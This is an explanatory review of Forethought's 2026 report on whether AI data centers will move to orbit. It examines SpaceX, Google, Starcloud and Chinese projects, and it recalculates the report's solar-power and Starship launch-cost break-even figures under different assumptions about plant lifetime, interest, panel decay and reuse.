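# Forethought's analysis of whether AI data centers will move to orbit

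## The report, its authors and the plans it assesses

An orbital data center is a group of AI computers carried on satellites and powered by the satellites' solar panels. In a September 2024 white paper, the startup Starcloud made the first widely noticed proposal to build large ones. Two years later, SpaceX holds a US license for up to a million such satellites, and Google is using AI chips in orbit to answer questions. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) assesses whether and when orbital data centers would make economic sense.

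Forethought is a small research group that Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded in mid-2024. It mostly studies what its founders call AI macrostrategy, or how the world should handle a possibly rapid transition to AI systems far more capable than people. Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse wrote the report on orbital data centers, which came out on 22 May 2026. Parrack, the lead author, is a physics PhD student at Stanford who works at Forethought on AI, space expansion and governance. The report's figures are the authors' estimates from early 2026.

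Parrack and Moorhouse have political as well as technical reasons for asking whether a meaningful fraction of new data center capacity, roughly more than 10%, will go to orbit within a few years. Data centers on the ground are subject to national and local law, but the law for computers in orbit is less clear, and a developer might exploit that. SpaceX, which offers the cheapest route to orbit, also builds leading AI models since buying the AI lab xAI. If a large share of the world's AI chips went up on its rockets, that one company would hold a great deal of power. Parrack and Moorhouse split the question into whether moving to orbit would pay, whether anyone can cool the machines, and how fast the shift could happen.

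### Gigawatts, queues and orbits

An AI data center on Earth is a building or group of buildings full of chips specialized for the arithmetic behind AI models. Builders measure its size by the electricity it draws, because they struggle to get enough electricity. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each top-end chip, with its share of the supporting equipment, draws one to two kilowatts, so a gigawatt of computing is between half a million and a million chips. Forethought estimates that the computing hardware costs $25.6 billion per gigawatt, excluding the building, power supply and cooling. It cites forecasts that companies will build perhaps 100 gigawatts of data centers on the ground by 2030.

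The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds an AI model. Thousands of chips work on the same problem and exchange results at every step, so they need very fast links to one another. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Each request is independent, so a modest group of chips can handle it without exchanging data with the rest. The distinction matters more in orbit than on the ground because satellites have to communicate by laser instead of cable.

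Companies began to consider unusual locations for data centers because the electricity grid could not keep up with demand. In many parts of the United States, a new data center can wait up to five years for a grid connection. Via Satellite's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centers could use up to 12% of US electricity by 2028. It also describes towns from Virginia to Amsterdam that object to the land, power and water that large campuses use. Many developers now use off-grid power, which they supply on site from gas turbines, solar panels or batteries. xAI reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation in Memphis, and OpenAI and Oracle ordered large turbines for campuses in Texas, but turbine makers also have backlogs of several years.

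Parrack and Moorhouse do not think any of this puts a hard limit on AI, because turbine factories can expand and a company willing to pay extra can combine gas, solar power and batteries. They are more interested in where a private power plant works best, since a developer who has given up on the grid has to pay for one anyway.

The proposed location is low Earth orbit, the region within about 2,000 kilometers of the surface. A satellite there circles the planet roughly sixteen times a day. In most such orbits, it passes through Earth's shadow on nearly every lap and has to run on batteries until it returns to sunlight. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, is almost always in sunlight. The orbit stays near that line because Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the bulge's gravity slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit. At the right tilt and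 height, the plane turns by about one degree a day, the same rate at which the Sun's direction changes as Earth travels around it. Orbits that turn at this rate are called sun-synchronous.

### Who wants to build them

SpaceX has the largest plan by far. On 30 January 2026 it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites, for a system of up to one million satellites. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company asked for altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers, with some satellites in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. Lasers would connect them to each other and to Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet constellation. In the application, SpaceX described the system as a first step toward a civilization that can harness the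 Sun's full power.

The FCC licensed the constellation, now named Starmind, on 25 November 2026. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports satellites of 70 to 75 meters and approved orbits at 500 to 1,002 kilometers. The license permits the constellation but does not guarantee that it will be built. Its first deadline falls in 2033, and Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales discloses having previously worked at Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned the FCC in the case.

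Forethought quotes a forecast by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that orbit will become the cheapest place for AI in two to three years, meaning 2028 or 2029. Musk has a commercial interest in rocket launches and a record of predicting dates that prove too early. Parrack and Moorhouse, though skeptics, extend his forecast only to three to five years. Others in the industry were more cautious when Via Satellite interviewed them in mid-2026. Avi Shabtai of Ramon.Space, which makes computers for spacecraft, expected "micro" data centers in orbit within three to five years. James Mason of the satellite company Planet thought small but useful clusters were two or three years away, but that orbital computing able to compete with the ground was closer to a decade away. Both men have a commercial interest in orbital computing, which makes their caution more credible.

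Google's effort, Project Suncatcher, is a research program, and Google has consistently described it as one. Under the plan, announced in November 2025, satellites carrying Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), would fly close together in a dawn-dusk orbit and share work over laser links. Google's early research found that neither physics nor cost rules this out, though cooling, links to the ground and reliability all needed work, according to Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025). Google and Planet planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027.

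The first satellite launched ahead of that date, on 1 October 2026. It is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs and about a kilowatt of solar power, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). The chips run a version of Gemma, a small Google model that anyone can download, for only 15 minutes at a time because the satellite cannot shed heat fast enough to run them longer. At the end of October, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit. Travis Beals, who leads the project, had called the flight "a very minimal test". The mission should last a year. Two more satellites are due in 2027 to test the connection between them, and Google has not said when, or whether, a working system would follow.

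Starcloud was the first to launch test hardware. Its 60-kilogram satellite, Starcloud-1, went up in November 2025 with a single Nvidia H100, a chip that ordinary AI data centers use by the thousand. In December 2025 the company ran the language model Gemma on it and trained a very small model, the first language model ever trained in orbit. Starcloud applied to the FCC in February 2026 for up to 88,000 satellites. In May it ordered Starlink laser terminals for its next 25 satellites, and in August it raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion. In the long run it wants to build something closer to a space station, with computing modules of roughly 40 megawatts each attached to a central spine. Parrack and Moorhouse found the company's published cost estimates too optimistic, but allowed that it may have engineering solutions they had not thought of.

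Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has shown less. Forethought lists it among the firms that favor a fleet of separate satellites over a single large station. In January 2026 Blue Origin announced TeraWave, a communications network of about 5,400 satellites that would carry data for data centers and other large customers on the ground. Building it would not require putting any AI chips in orbit.

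By May 2026, China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 operational satellites, more than Google or Starcloud had, and had run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in orbit. Chinese planners had announced another constellation, of 200,000 satellites, in January 2026.

The demonstrations have shown that modern AI chips work in low Earth orbit, but they have little bearing on cost. Suncatcher's prototype has about a kilowatt of solar power, while Parrack and Moorhouse do their calculations in gigawatts, a unit a million times larger.

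### The argument, premise by premise

Parrack and Moorhouse do not number their premises, but their case needs six.

1. Sunlight in orbit makes power cheap once launch is cheap. A panel in a dawn-dusk orbit yields three to five times the energy of the same panel at a good site on the ground, and it needs no weatherproofing. What it does need is a ride. Everything therefore turns on the launch cost, the dollars spent to put one kilogram into low Earth orbit. Forethought estimates that orbital solar power matches off-grid solar power on Earth at a launch cost of about $250 per kilogram, and beats every current source on the ground at about $50.

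2. Starship reaches about $100 per kilogram. Starship is the large two-stage rocket that SpaceX is developing, and Forethought sees no other vehicle that could do the job soon. The authors put the launch cost at the time of writing at roughly $1,500 per kilogram. Getting to $100 takes full reuse, which means recovering and reflying both the booster and the upper stage, about ten times each. By Canales's count, Starship had reached orbit twice as of 1 December 2026.

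3. Light radiators can shed the heat. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and in a vacuum there is no air or water to carry that heat away. A satellite has to radiate it into space as infrared light from large panels. The radiators on the International Space Station manage about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought thinks that carbon-fiber panels could manage roughly 170 to 360, a range that no one has yet shown in flight at the scale a data center would need.

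4. Losses from unrepaired chips stay near 9% a year. On Earth a technician pulls out a dead chip and slots in a new one. In orbit the chip stays dead, and the solar panels and radiators that served it go to waste. The 9% comes from failures that Meta recorded in one of its own clusters on the ground. It compounds: after five years 0.91⁵, or about 62%, of the chips still work.

5. Data links suffice for valuable work. Forethought considers inference a natural fit for satellites and doubts that early ones could train the largest models, because the lasers between them carry too little data. The premise then holds only if inference by itself is worth the trouble, or if somebody demonstrates much faster links.

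6. Regulators and orbits can take thousands of launches a year. Federal aviation approvals capped Starship at 145 launches a year when the authors wrote. They think the cap would have to rise at least 35-fold, to about 5,000. Each launch would also add satellites to orbits that already hold a good deal of debris.

Launch cost is the most important number in this argument because it determines how much it costs to make up for other shortfalls. If the radiators are heavier than hoped, or more chips fail, an operator can launch extra hardware to compensate, which is tolerable at $50 per kilogram but might be ruinous at $250. Cheaper launches would not help with the last two premises, because they would not make laser links faster or oblige regulators to approve 5,000 launches a year.

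Parrack and Moorhouse conclude from these premises that orbital data centers probably will not make up a meaningful share of the world's AI computing before 2030. But they think that if Starship's development stays roughly on track, orbital data centers could match those on the ground for total cost within three to five years of early 2026, at a launch cost of around $100 per kilogram. They find it credible that space could then take much, or even most, of the new capacity companies build during the 2030s. They came away more favorable to the idea than they had expected.

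The forecast assumes that demand for data centers keeps growing and that no transformative AI arrives first, meaning AI that changes the economy about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The second assumption is understandable, because AI that could do the work of rocket engineers might bring a reusable Starship forward by years. It might also change how much computing people want and what they will pay for it, making a cost model built on early 2026 prices of little use. But excluding transformative AI is a major limitation, especially for Forethought, which describes its focus as the possibility that better-than-human AI is coming soon.

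## Solar power in orbit compared with power on the ground

The economic case for orbital data centers depends first on whether a solar panel in space can undercut a power plant on the ground.

Engineers usually compare power sources by levelized cost of energy, which is the lifetime cost of a source divided by the energy it delivers. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) defines it as the cost of a plant "over its economic life", in a passage quoted by the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group. The length of that life matters a great deal when comparing solar power in orbit with power on the ground. One kilowatt delivered without a break for five years adds up to 43.8 megawatt-hours, so if the equipment costs $4,380, the levelized cost is $100 per megawatt-hour. If the same equipment runs for 20 years, the figure drops to $25, leaving aside fuel and interest.

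Levelized cost also doesn't account for when power is generated. A megawatt-hour from a solar farm at noon counts the same as one from a gas plant at midnight, although a data center needs power at both times. For reasons like this, the EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) calls direct comparisons of levelized cost between technologies misleading.

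Orbit's advantage over a solar farm comes mostly from a higher capacity factor, which is a panel's average output as a share of its rated output. Night, cloud and low sun limit the capacity factor to 20–30% at a good site on Earth, compared with 90–95% in a dawn-dusk orbit. Sunlight is also stronger in orbit, at 1,361 watts per square meter, because there is no atmosphere to weaken it.

Forethought calculates that a panel in orbit gets three to five times the energy by multiplying both capacity factors by 1,361 watts per square meter. That gives an average of 1,220 to 1,290 watts of sunlight per square meter in orbit and 270 to 410 on the ground. The ground figure is too high because manufacturers rate ground panels at 1,000 watts per square meter. A capacity factor of 20–30% therefore means the equivalent of 200 to 300 watts, and the true advantage is nearer four to six times. This error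 doesn't affect Forethought's cost model, which counts panels by their rated watts. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, gives an advantage of up to eight times, but compared with a ground panel at middle latitudes, where few people would choose to build an off-grid solar plant.

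### The cost of one continuous kilowatt

That model, in Appendix D of the report, calculates the cost of the equipment needed to supply one kilowatt of continuous power in orbit and on the ground. It then finds the launch cost at which the two costs are equal.

On the orbital side, Parrack and Moorhouse assume ordinary silicon cells of the kind Starlink uses, in sunlight 95% of the time. Radiation wears these cells down, and the authors assume a loss of 8% a year. After five years, the design life of the satellite, 0.92⁵ or 65.9% of the original output remains. An array that must still supply a kilowatt at the end has to start out larger:

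1,000 W ÷ (0.95 × 0.659) = 1,597 W

The authors estimate the weight and cost of two arrays of that size. The first resembles the array on Starlink's V3 satellite, which they estimate yields 91 watts per kilogram and costs $0.75 per watt. It would weigh 17.56 kilograms and cost $1,198. The second is a lighter design that they worked out on paper, component by component. At 189 watts per kilogram and $0.471 per watt, it would weigh 8.43 kilograms and cost $752.

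Solar power takes more equipment on the ground than in orbit. A ground plant with gas backup costs $5,590, which covers 3,500 watts of panels ($2,975), 12 hours of batteries ($1,500), a gas turbine that runs a tenth of the time ($562), five years of fuel and upkeep ($153) and $400 of other equipment. Without gas, the plant has to get through several cloudy days on stored power. It then costs $20,307, which covers 4,643 watts of panels ($5,107), 80 hours of batteries ($14,000) and $1,200 of other equipment.

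Part of that gap comes from different battery and panel prices. Batteries are priced at $175 per kilowatt-hour and panels at $1.10 per watt for the plant without gas, compared with $125 and $0.85 for the plant with gas. At the lower prices, the plant without gas would cost about $15,100, still far more than the plant with gas.

Cost parity follows from one line of arithmetic. Whatever the operator saves by buying the orbital array instead of the ground plant is available for launching it, so

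parity launch cost = (ground cost − array cost) ÷ array mass

The break-even launch price for the Starlink-like array against solar with gas backup is ($5,590 − $1,198) ÷ 17.56, or $250 per kilogram, which is the threshold Forethought reports. The lighter array breaks even with the same plant at $574 per kilogram. Against the plant that relies on batteries alone, the break-even prices are $1,088 per kilogram for the Starlink-like array and $2,320 for the lighter one.

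That last number is better read as evidence that replacing gas with 80 hours of batteries is very expensive. Taken literally, it means that a light enough array in orbit was already the cheaper way to power a data center in early 2026, because it is above the $1,500 per kilogram that Forethought gives as the launch cost at that time.

### Five years or twenty

All four crossings depend on Appendix D's assumption that the ground plant is written off over five years, the same period as the satellite. Five years makes sense for the satellite, because Starlink satellites last about that long and by then newer chips will have made the old ones poor value. But the ground plant's panels, batteries and turbine can go on to power the next set of chips, and probably the one after that.

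The appendix gives no reason for the short life. Parrack and Moorhouse spread the ground building costs over 20 years in the report's table of total costs, so the two calculations are inconsistent. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Parrack and Moorhouse discussed the report, raised the related objection that an operator on Earth can keep the building and power plant and replace only the chips, while a satellite has to come down after five years whatever its condition.

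Of the $5,590 for solar with gas backup, $5,437 is equipment and $153 is fuel and upkeep. If the equipment lasts 20 years, five years of use accounts for a quarter of the equipment cost, or $1,359. Adding fuel and upkeep gives $1,512. The Starlink-like array then reaches parity at ($1,512 − $1,198) ÷ 17.56, or about $18 per kilogram, and the lighter array at about $90.

Those figures overcorrect because they ignore the cost of capital. A company that buys a 20-year plant ties up its money for much longer than one that buys a five-year satellite. The standard correction uses the capital recovery factor, r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ), to convert the purchase price into equal yearly payments over n years at a chosen interest rate r. At 8%, the yearly payment is 10.2% of the price over 20 years and 25.0% over five. Five years of the ground plant then cost the equivalent of $2,211 up front, plus $122 for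 fuel. Parity is about $65 per kilogram for the Starlink-like array and $187 for the lighter one.

Batteries that cycle every day may not last 20 years. If the operator replaces them once, after ten years, the crossings at 8% interest rise to $81 and $221. Ground panels also lose a little output each year, which Forethought leaves out, and two decades of upkeep would add some cost. These corrections favor orbit, but they don't raise the crossing back to the original $250.

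| Ground plant | Life of ground plant | Parity, Starlink-like array ($/kg) | Parity, lighter array ($/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with gas backup | 5 years | 250 | 574 |
| Solar with gas backup | 20 years, no interest | 18 | 90 |
| Solar with gas backup | 20 years, 8% interest | 65 | 187 |
| Same, batteries replaced once | 20 years, 8% interest | 81 | 221 |
| Solar with batteries only | 5 years | 1,088 | 2,320 |
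| Solar with batteries only | 20 years, no interest | 221 | 513 |
| Solar with batteries only | 20 years, 8% interest | 402 | 890 |

Five years may be defensible for a developer who builds a private plant only to cover the wait for a grid connection. Even then, the developer could resell the panels and turbines, and the turbines might fetch a good price because they are currently scarce. The five-year crossings are therefore best read as upper limits.

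The price data centers pay for electricity provides a check that doesn't require assuming a lifetime for the ground plant. van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, puts the energy bill of a one-gigawatt data center on the ground at about $0.6 billion a year, which is $600 per kilowatt per year, or $68 per megawatt-hour. At 8% interest, an orbital array that has to beat that bill for five years reaches parity at about $68 per kilogram if it is Starlink-like and $195 if it is the lighter design. These figures are close to those for the 20-year ground plant, which suggests that 20 years is the right order of magnitude.

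Google's estimate looks more favorable to orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took the mass and power of a whole Starlink V2 Mini satellite, 575 kilograms for about 28 kilowatts, and found that at $200 per kilogram, launch would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of a five-year life. American data centers pay between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt for a year of power, depending on region and efficiency, so they judged the two roughly comparable. But the $810 leaves out the cost of building the satellite and the decay of its solar cells, and they say that the comparison isn't a full economic analysis. The figure also falls within the American range only because that range is so wide. Launches would have to cost about $140 per kilogram to match the cheapest power on the ground.

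### How heavy, costly and durable the panels are

If the plant on the ground lasts longer, much less money is left over for launches, and errors in the estimates for the orbital array matter more.

The mass is one of the weaker numbers. Forethought derives its 91 watts per kilogram from a Starlink V3 array of 257 square meters, 554 kilograms and 50,400 watts. When a reader asked where these figures came from, another traced the area to a SpaceX filing and worked out that Forethought had calculated the wattage from that area, assuming a cell efficiency of 20%. The second reader said this wattage was 2.5 times what Musk had claimed. Neither reader could find a source for the mass. The authors replied that the power and scale were consistent with SpaceX's specifications once the satellite moves to a dawn-dusk orbit, but didn't give a source for the mass. Van Berkel gives a higher figure of 100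 kilowatts for a V3 array of about the same size, assuming 30% efficiency.

A survey range gives a rough check on the Starlink-like array's 91 watts per kilogram. *Orbital Data Centers*, by Turyshev (2026) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses 30 to 165 watts per kilogram for complete spacecraft arrays, including structure and wiring. The Starlink-like array is near the middle of that range, and the lighter one, at 189, is above it. An array with 30 watts per kilogram would weigh 53 kilograms per continuous kilowatt, which would lower parity to about $83 per kilogram even against the five-year ground plant.

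The price of the cells could matter more than their weight. Most spacecraft use cells with three layers of different semiconductors, which withstand radiation well but are expensive. Nanowerk's *Radiation-tolerant perovskite solar cells could replace costly gallium arsenide in space* (2026) gives a price of $50 to $150 per watt for space-grade cells and under 30 cents for ordinary silicon panels on Earth. Forethought concludes that using silicon in orbit would reduce the cost by roughly two orders of magnitude, or around 99%. *The Return of Silicon Solar Cells to Space* (Richards, Kimber and colleagues, 2026) estimates a saving of 85–90%. A 90% saving on $50 cells leaves a price of $5 per watt, at which the 1,597-watt array would cost almost $8,000, more than the whole five-year ground plant with gas. Solar power in orbit would then cost more than power on the ground even if launch were free.

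The $5 figure is probably too pessimistic for SpaceX. Richards and colleagues attribute most of the upfront cost to the space-qualified glass that covers the cells, and a company that builds thousands of satellites a year has good reason to make that glass cheaply. pv Europe's *New silicon cells take aim at the cost of space power* describes a similar effort to cut costs by a US start-up, Source Energy, and Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, so the price may fall for others too. There still isn't much room for error, because a finished array has to cost less than $1.46 per watt, before launch costs, to compete with a 20-year ground plant with gas backup at 8% interest. Forethought assumes an array cost of $0.75 per watt.

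Parrack and Moorhouse probably overestimate how fast solar cells decay in orbit, which weakens their own case. They support their figure of 8% a year with a finding, which they credit to Lupo and colleagues, that silicon cells on small satellites lost 10–15% of their output in six months. Kenzhegarayeva, Alipbayev and Zhauyt (2025), in *Degradation Modeling and Telemetry-Based Analysis of Solar Cells in LEO*, report the same range for tiny satellites with thinly coated cells at around 500 kilometers. That range alone would suggest losses of well over 8% a year, unless the decay slows sharply after the first months. But better-protected spacecraft lost less than 5% in their first year, and the silicon panels on one small research satellite, MinXSS-1, lost about 2.8% in twelve months. None of these numbers deserves much weight alone, because the paper is not entirely consistent. Its summary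 gives coated silicon a loss of 25–35% in six months, about twice what its own modeling shows.

The glass seems to account for the difference. Grovogui (2023), in a presentation for the Aerospace Corporation, reported that during a geomagnetic storm, cells in orbit behind glass as thin as a thousandth of an inch showed minimal degradation, while bare cells lost a lot of voltage. Turyshev assumes that arrays keep 75–95% of their output to the end of a mission, while Forethought assumes 66%. If the cells lost only 3% a year, the Starlink-like array would weigh 13.5 kilograms and cost $919, and the launch price at which it matches the 20-year ground plant at 8% interest would rise from $65 to $105 per kilogram. The better glass that slows the decay adds weight and cost, so an operator would keep only part of that gain.

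The array is oversized so that it still delivers full power after five years. By then, Forethought expects more than a third of the chips to have failed, and failed chips need no electricity. Forethought notes that a smaller array might therefore be enough, but didn't model this possible further saving.

### Why the report also gives $50 per kilogram

Forethought's other threshold, about $50 per kilogram, is the launch cost at which orbital solar power becomes cheaper than the cheapest power on Earth. At that launch cost, the Starlink-like array costs $2,076 per continuous kilowatt, including launch. Divided by 43.8 megawatt-hours, that is $47 per megawatt-hour. The lighter array comes to $27 per megawatt-hour. Forethought's own range is $25 to $45.

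The ground figures in this comparison are levelized costs. They cover electricity as it leaves the generator, whenever the generator runs, and spread the cost of the plant over its full economic life. They don't include batteries for supplying power at night. Orbital solar therefore has to beat a much lower price than the $128 per megawatt-hour for the solar plant with gas backup when it is used for only five years.

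Neither threshold is quite the right test. The $50 comparison favors the ground because it sets nearly continuous power in orbit against ground power that may stop at sunset, while the $250 comparison favors orbit. The right threshold for a data center that runs day and night on a plant with a normal working life lies between the two, as do the recalculated crossings of $65 and $187.

The claim that orbital power at $50 per kilogram would be cheaper than any current source on Earth also depends on which plants count. Parrack and Moorhouse compare orbit with the median for each technology. The investment bank Lazard publishes a widely used annual survey of American power costs, and its July 2026 edition, as Utility Dive reports, gives these ranges for plants without subsidies:

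| Source | Levelized cost ($/MWh) |
|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 37–99 |
| Large-scale solar | 40–98 |
| Combined-cycle gas | 51–129 |
| Gas turbines for peak demand | 144–276 |

A combined-cycle plant uses waste heat from its turbine to make more electricity, which makes it suited to running all day. Power from the Starlink-like array would cost $47 per megawatt-hour, less than the middle of every range but more than power from the cheapest wind and solar farms. To match wind at $37, launches would have to cost about $24 per kilogram. Power from the lighter array would cost $27, less than all of the ground sources.

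### Prices on the ground since the report

Power on the ground has mostly become more expensive in the past year, which makes solar power in orbit more competitive. Lazard's *LCOE+* (2026) still ranks unsubsidized renewables as the cheapest new plants but finds cost pressure on every kind of generation. pv magazine's *U.S. solar LCOE on the rise, says Lazard* (2026) attributes an 18% rise in the cost of US solar to higher capital costs, interest rates, tariffs and supply problems. The worldwide rise was smaller. PV Tech (2026) reports a BloombergNEF estimate of $39 per megawatt-hour for simple solar farms in 2025, up 6%.

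Forethought's price for installed panels, $0.85 per watt, now looks low for the United States. The Institute for Energy Research quotes an EIA figure of about $1.38 per watt. Using that price for the 20-year plant with gas backup raises parity for the Starlink-like array from $65 to about $108 per kilogram. The turbine makes up only a tenth of the plant's cost, so no plausible change in its price would matter as much. Doubling the turbine's price adds about $13 per kilogram.

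Battery costs have halved in five years, according to Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026). Wood Mackenzie's *Four-hour battery storage now beats gas peaking on cost globally* (2026) finds four-hour batteries cheaper than simple gas turbines in all 43 markets where the firm modeled both. In the United States, however, Colthorpe (2026) reports in *Lazard* that storage costs rose in 2026 after restrictions on Chinese cells came into force. The cost of power from the cheapest American solar farms with storage rose from $50 to $61 per megawatt-hour in a year, according to TaiyangNews' *Lazard*. The 20-year plant with gas backup works out to about $67 at 8% interest, which is close to that figure, so the recalculation is at least roughly right.

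Wood Mackenzie's finding doesn't mean that a data center can do without gas, because four hours of storage will cover an evening peak in demand but not three days of cloud. Forethought found that even if batteries fell to $50 per kilowatt-hour, orbit with the Starlink-like array would be cheaper than a ground plant backed only by batteries at launch prices below $519 per kilogram. Parrack and Moorhouse took this as a sign that orbit's advantage is robust. It is less robust against a 20-year plant, for which the same batteries lower the break-even launch price to about $170 per kilogram at 8% interest.

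The wait for a gas turbine could still push a developer toward the expensive plant. Rystad Energy reports that order books are full for three years, with the big manufacturers committed to 2028 and beyond. Some developers are turning to fuel cells instead. A developer who can get neither gas nor a grid connection has to compare orbit with solar and batteries alone, and in that comparison a launch cost of $400 per kilogram would make orbit competitive. Batteries could also run short. A reader of Forethought's report pointed out that 80 hours of storage for 100 gigawatts of data centers is 8 terawatt-hours, or several years of the world's current battery production. The same reader noted that solar output at a good site varies about twofold between seasons, which 80 hours of storage can't smooth out, so the plant would need more panels, at perhaps 10% extra cost. The authors agreed that both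 points make power on the ground look worse.

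## The cost of launching a kilogram

The recalculated crossings of $65 and $187 per kilogram, like Forethought's own $250, are far below current launch prices. Whether SpaceX can reach them depends mostly on how many times it can fly the same rocket.

The rocket accounts for most of the cost of a launch. Forethought estimates that a Starship costs $90 million to build, with $60 million for the booster and $30 million for the upper stage. Filling it takes about 4,500 tonnes of liquid oxygen and methane, which cost roughly $900,000 in total. The rest is operations, which covers the launch site, its staff and, if the rocket comes back, getting it ready to fly again. Flying the rocket ten times spreads the $90 million over ten loads of cargo instead of charging it all to one.

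Forethought's model puts that reasoning into one formula:

launch cost = (booster cost ÷ booster flights + upper-stage cost ÷ upper-stage flights + operations) ÷ payload

If both stages last ten flights, each flight uses up $6 million of booster and $3 million of upper stage. Operations add $5 million, for a total of $14 million. Divided by a payload of 150 tonnes, that is about $93 per kilogram, which Forethought rounds to $100 for its middle scenario. The model gives these results for other numbers of flights:

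| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Build cost per flight ($M) | Operations ($M) | Payload (tonnes) | Launch cost ($/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 5 | 200 | 475 |
| 10 | 1 | 36 | 5 | 180 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 150 | 93 |
| 25 | 25 | 3.6 | 4 | 150 | 51 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.8 | 3 | 150 | 32 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.9 | 2 | 150 | 19 |

The rocket carries less payload as SpaceX recovers more of it, because a stage that returns needs landing fuel and steering fins. Reusing the booster alone still halves the cost, and reusing the upper stage as well more than halves it again. Further savings are smaller, because at 25 flights the rocket itself accounts for under $4 million per launch.

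Every launch needs propellant and a ground crew, however often the rocket is reused. Forethought estimates that these cost $0.9 million and $1.1 million per launch, which sets a floor of about $13 per kilogram for a 150-tonne payload. SpaceX says a later version of Starship will carry 200 tonnes, which would lower the floor to $10.

### What the $93 depends on

The low costs in the bottom half of the table depend heavily on the operations column. Forethought assumes that operations costs fall from $5 million to $2 million per flight as the number of flights rises, but $2 million is its estimate for propellant and ground crew alone. The $19 case therefore leaves no money for inspecting or repairing a rocket that flies 100 times. If operations stayed at $5 million, 100 flights would bring the cost down only to $39 per kilogram, and even a rocket that never wore out would bring it down only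 to $33.

In the ten-flight case, subtracting the same $2 million leaves $3 million per flight to refurbish both stages, about 3% of what they cost to build. Forethought doesn't explain that allowance, and it uses the same $5 million for an expendable rocket, so it doesn't seem to have priced refurbishment separately. Every extra million dollars per flight adds about $7 per kilogram. If refurbishing the upper stage raised operating costs to $25 million per flight, building a new one each time would cost SpaceX the same.

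Payload matters about as much. The heaviest load Starship had put into orbit by early December 2026 was about 44 tonnes of satellites. The rocket may be able to lift more, since a test flight needn't carry a full load, but $14 million spread over 44 tonnes is $318 per kilogram. Payload also depends on the orbit. Earth's rotation adds about 420 meters per second to the speed of a rocket launched east from Texas. A rocket bound for a dawn-dusk orbit, which passes near the poles, loses that help and can carry less. Forethought's table gives payloads to low Earth orbit without allowing for this.

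| Change to the ten-flight case | Launch cost ($/kg) |
|---|---|
| No change | 93 |
| Operations cost $10 million | 127 |
| Operations cost $20 million | 193 |
| Payload of 200 tonnes | 70 |
| Payload of 120 tonnes | 117 |
| Payload of 100 tonnes | 140 |
| Payload of 100 tonnes and operations of $10 million | 190 |
| Rocket costs $180 million to build | 153 |
| Upper stage lasts five flights | 113 |
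| Upper stage lasts two flights | 173 |

The cost would fall below Forethought's threshold of $250 per kilogram if the upper stage flew just twice, or if only the booster were reused. Assuming a 20-year life for a ground plant gives stricter thresholds of $187 and $65 per kilogram. If operations cost $5 million, both stages would have to last about four flights to reach $187 and about 19 to reach $65.

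These lifetimes are averages that have to include the rockets SpaceX loses. Suppose each flight has a one-in-ten chance of destroying a stage. If the stage never wears out, it lasts ten flights on average. If SpaceX retires each stage after its tenth flight, the average drops to 6.5 and the launch cost rises to about $125.

Forethought bases its view of how many times Starship could be reused on Falcon, SpaceX's current main rocket. One Falcon booster has been reused 33 times, and around 15 reuses is typical. This is good evidence about boosters, but Falcon's upper stage, the part that reaches orbit, burns up or stays in space after one flight. The table's 25-flight row, which Forethought labels "like Falcon", assumes that Starship's upper stage will last as long as a Falcon booster, although it returns at a much higher speed and gets much hotter. SpaceX has no comparable record of reusing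 upper stages.

### Cost and price

Forethought's model counts what SpaceX spends on a launch, but the $1,500 per kilogram that Forethought gives as today's launch cost is roughly what a customer pays. In the model, even a Starship that flew only once would cost just $475 per kilogram. Forethought's fifteenfold reduction, from $1,500 to $100, therefore compares a price with a cost. The cost itself falls about fivefold between a Starship that flies once and one that flies ten times.

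The difference between what a launch costs SpaceX and what it charges matters little when SpaceX launches its own satellites, but it matters a great deal to Starcloud or Google. Forethought expects that once Starship is fully reusable, SpaceX will be the only company selling cheap heavy launches for several years. During that time, it could charge as much as customers are willing to pay, even if that is more than its costs.

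SpaceX only has to be somewhat cheaper than other rocket companies to win communications satellite launches, but data center companies also have the option of staying on the ground. SpaceX therefore couldn't sell them many launches above the price at which orbit and ground break even, though it could charge just below that price and keep most of the savings. If launches cost SpaceX $93 per kilogram, charging about twice that would bring the price to $187, the point at which the lighter solar array loses its whole advantage over a 20-year ground plant. Orbit could then save money for SpaceX's own data centers but not for anyone else's.

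SpaceX might also want to keep prices low for a while. Forethought argues that SpaceX has a strategic reason to build orbital data centers even at an initial loss, because proving the design and securing orbits early would give it a lead that would last even after competitors had similar rockets. But this is a much weaker reason to subsidize the data centers of Google, which competes with SpaceX in AI.

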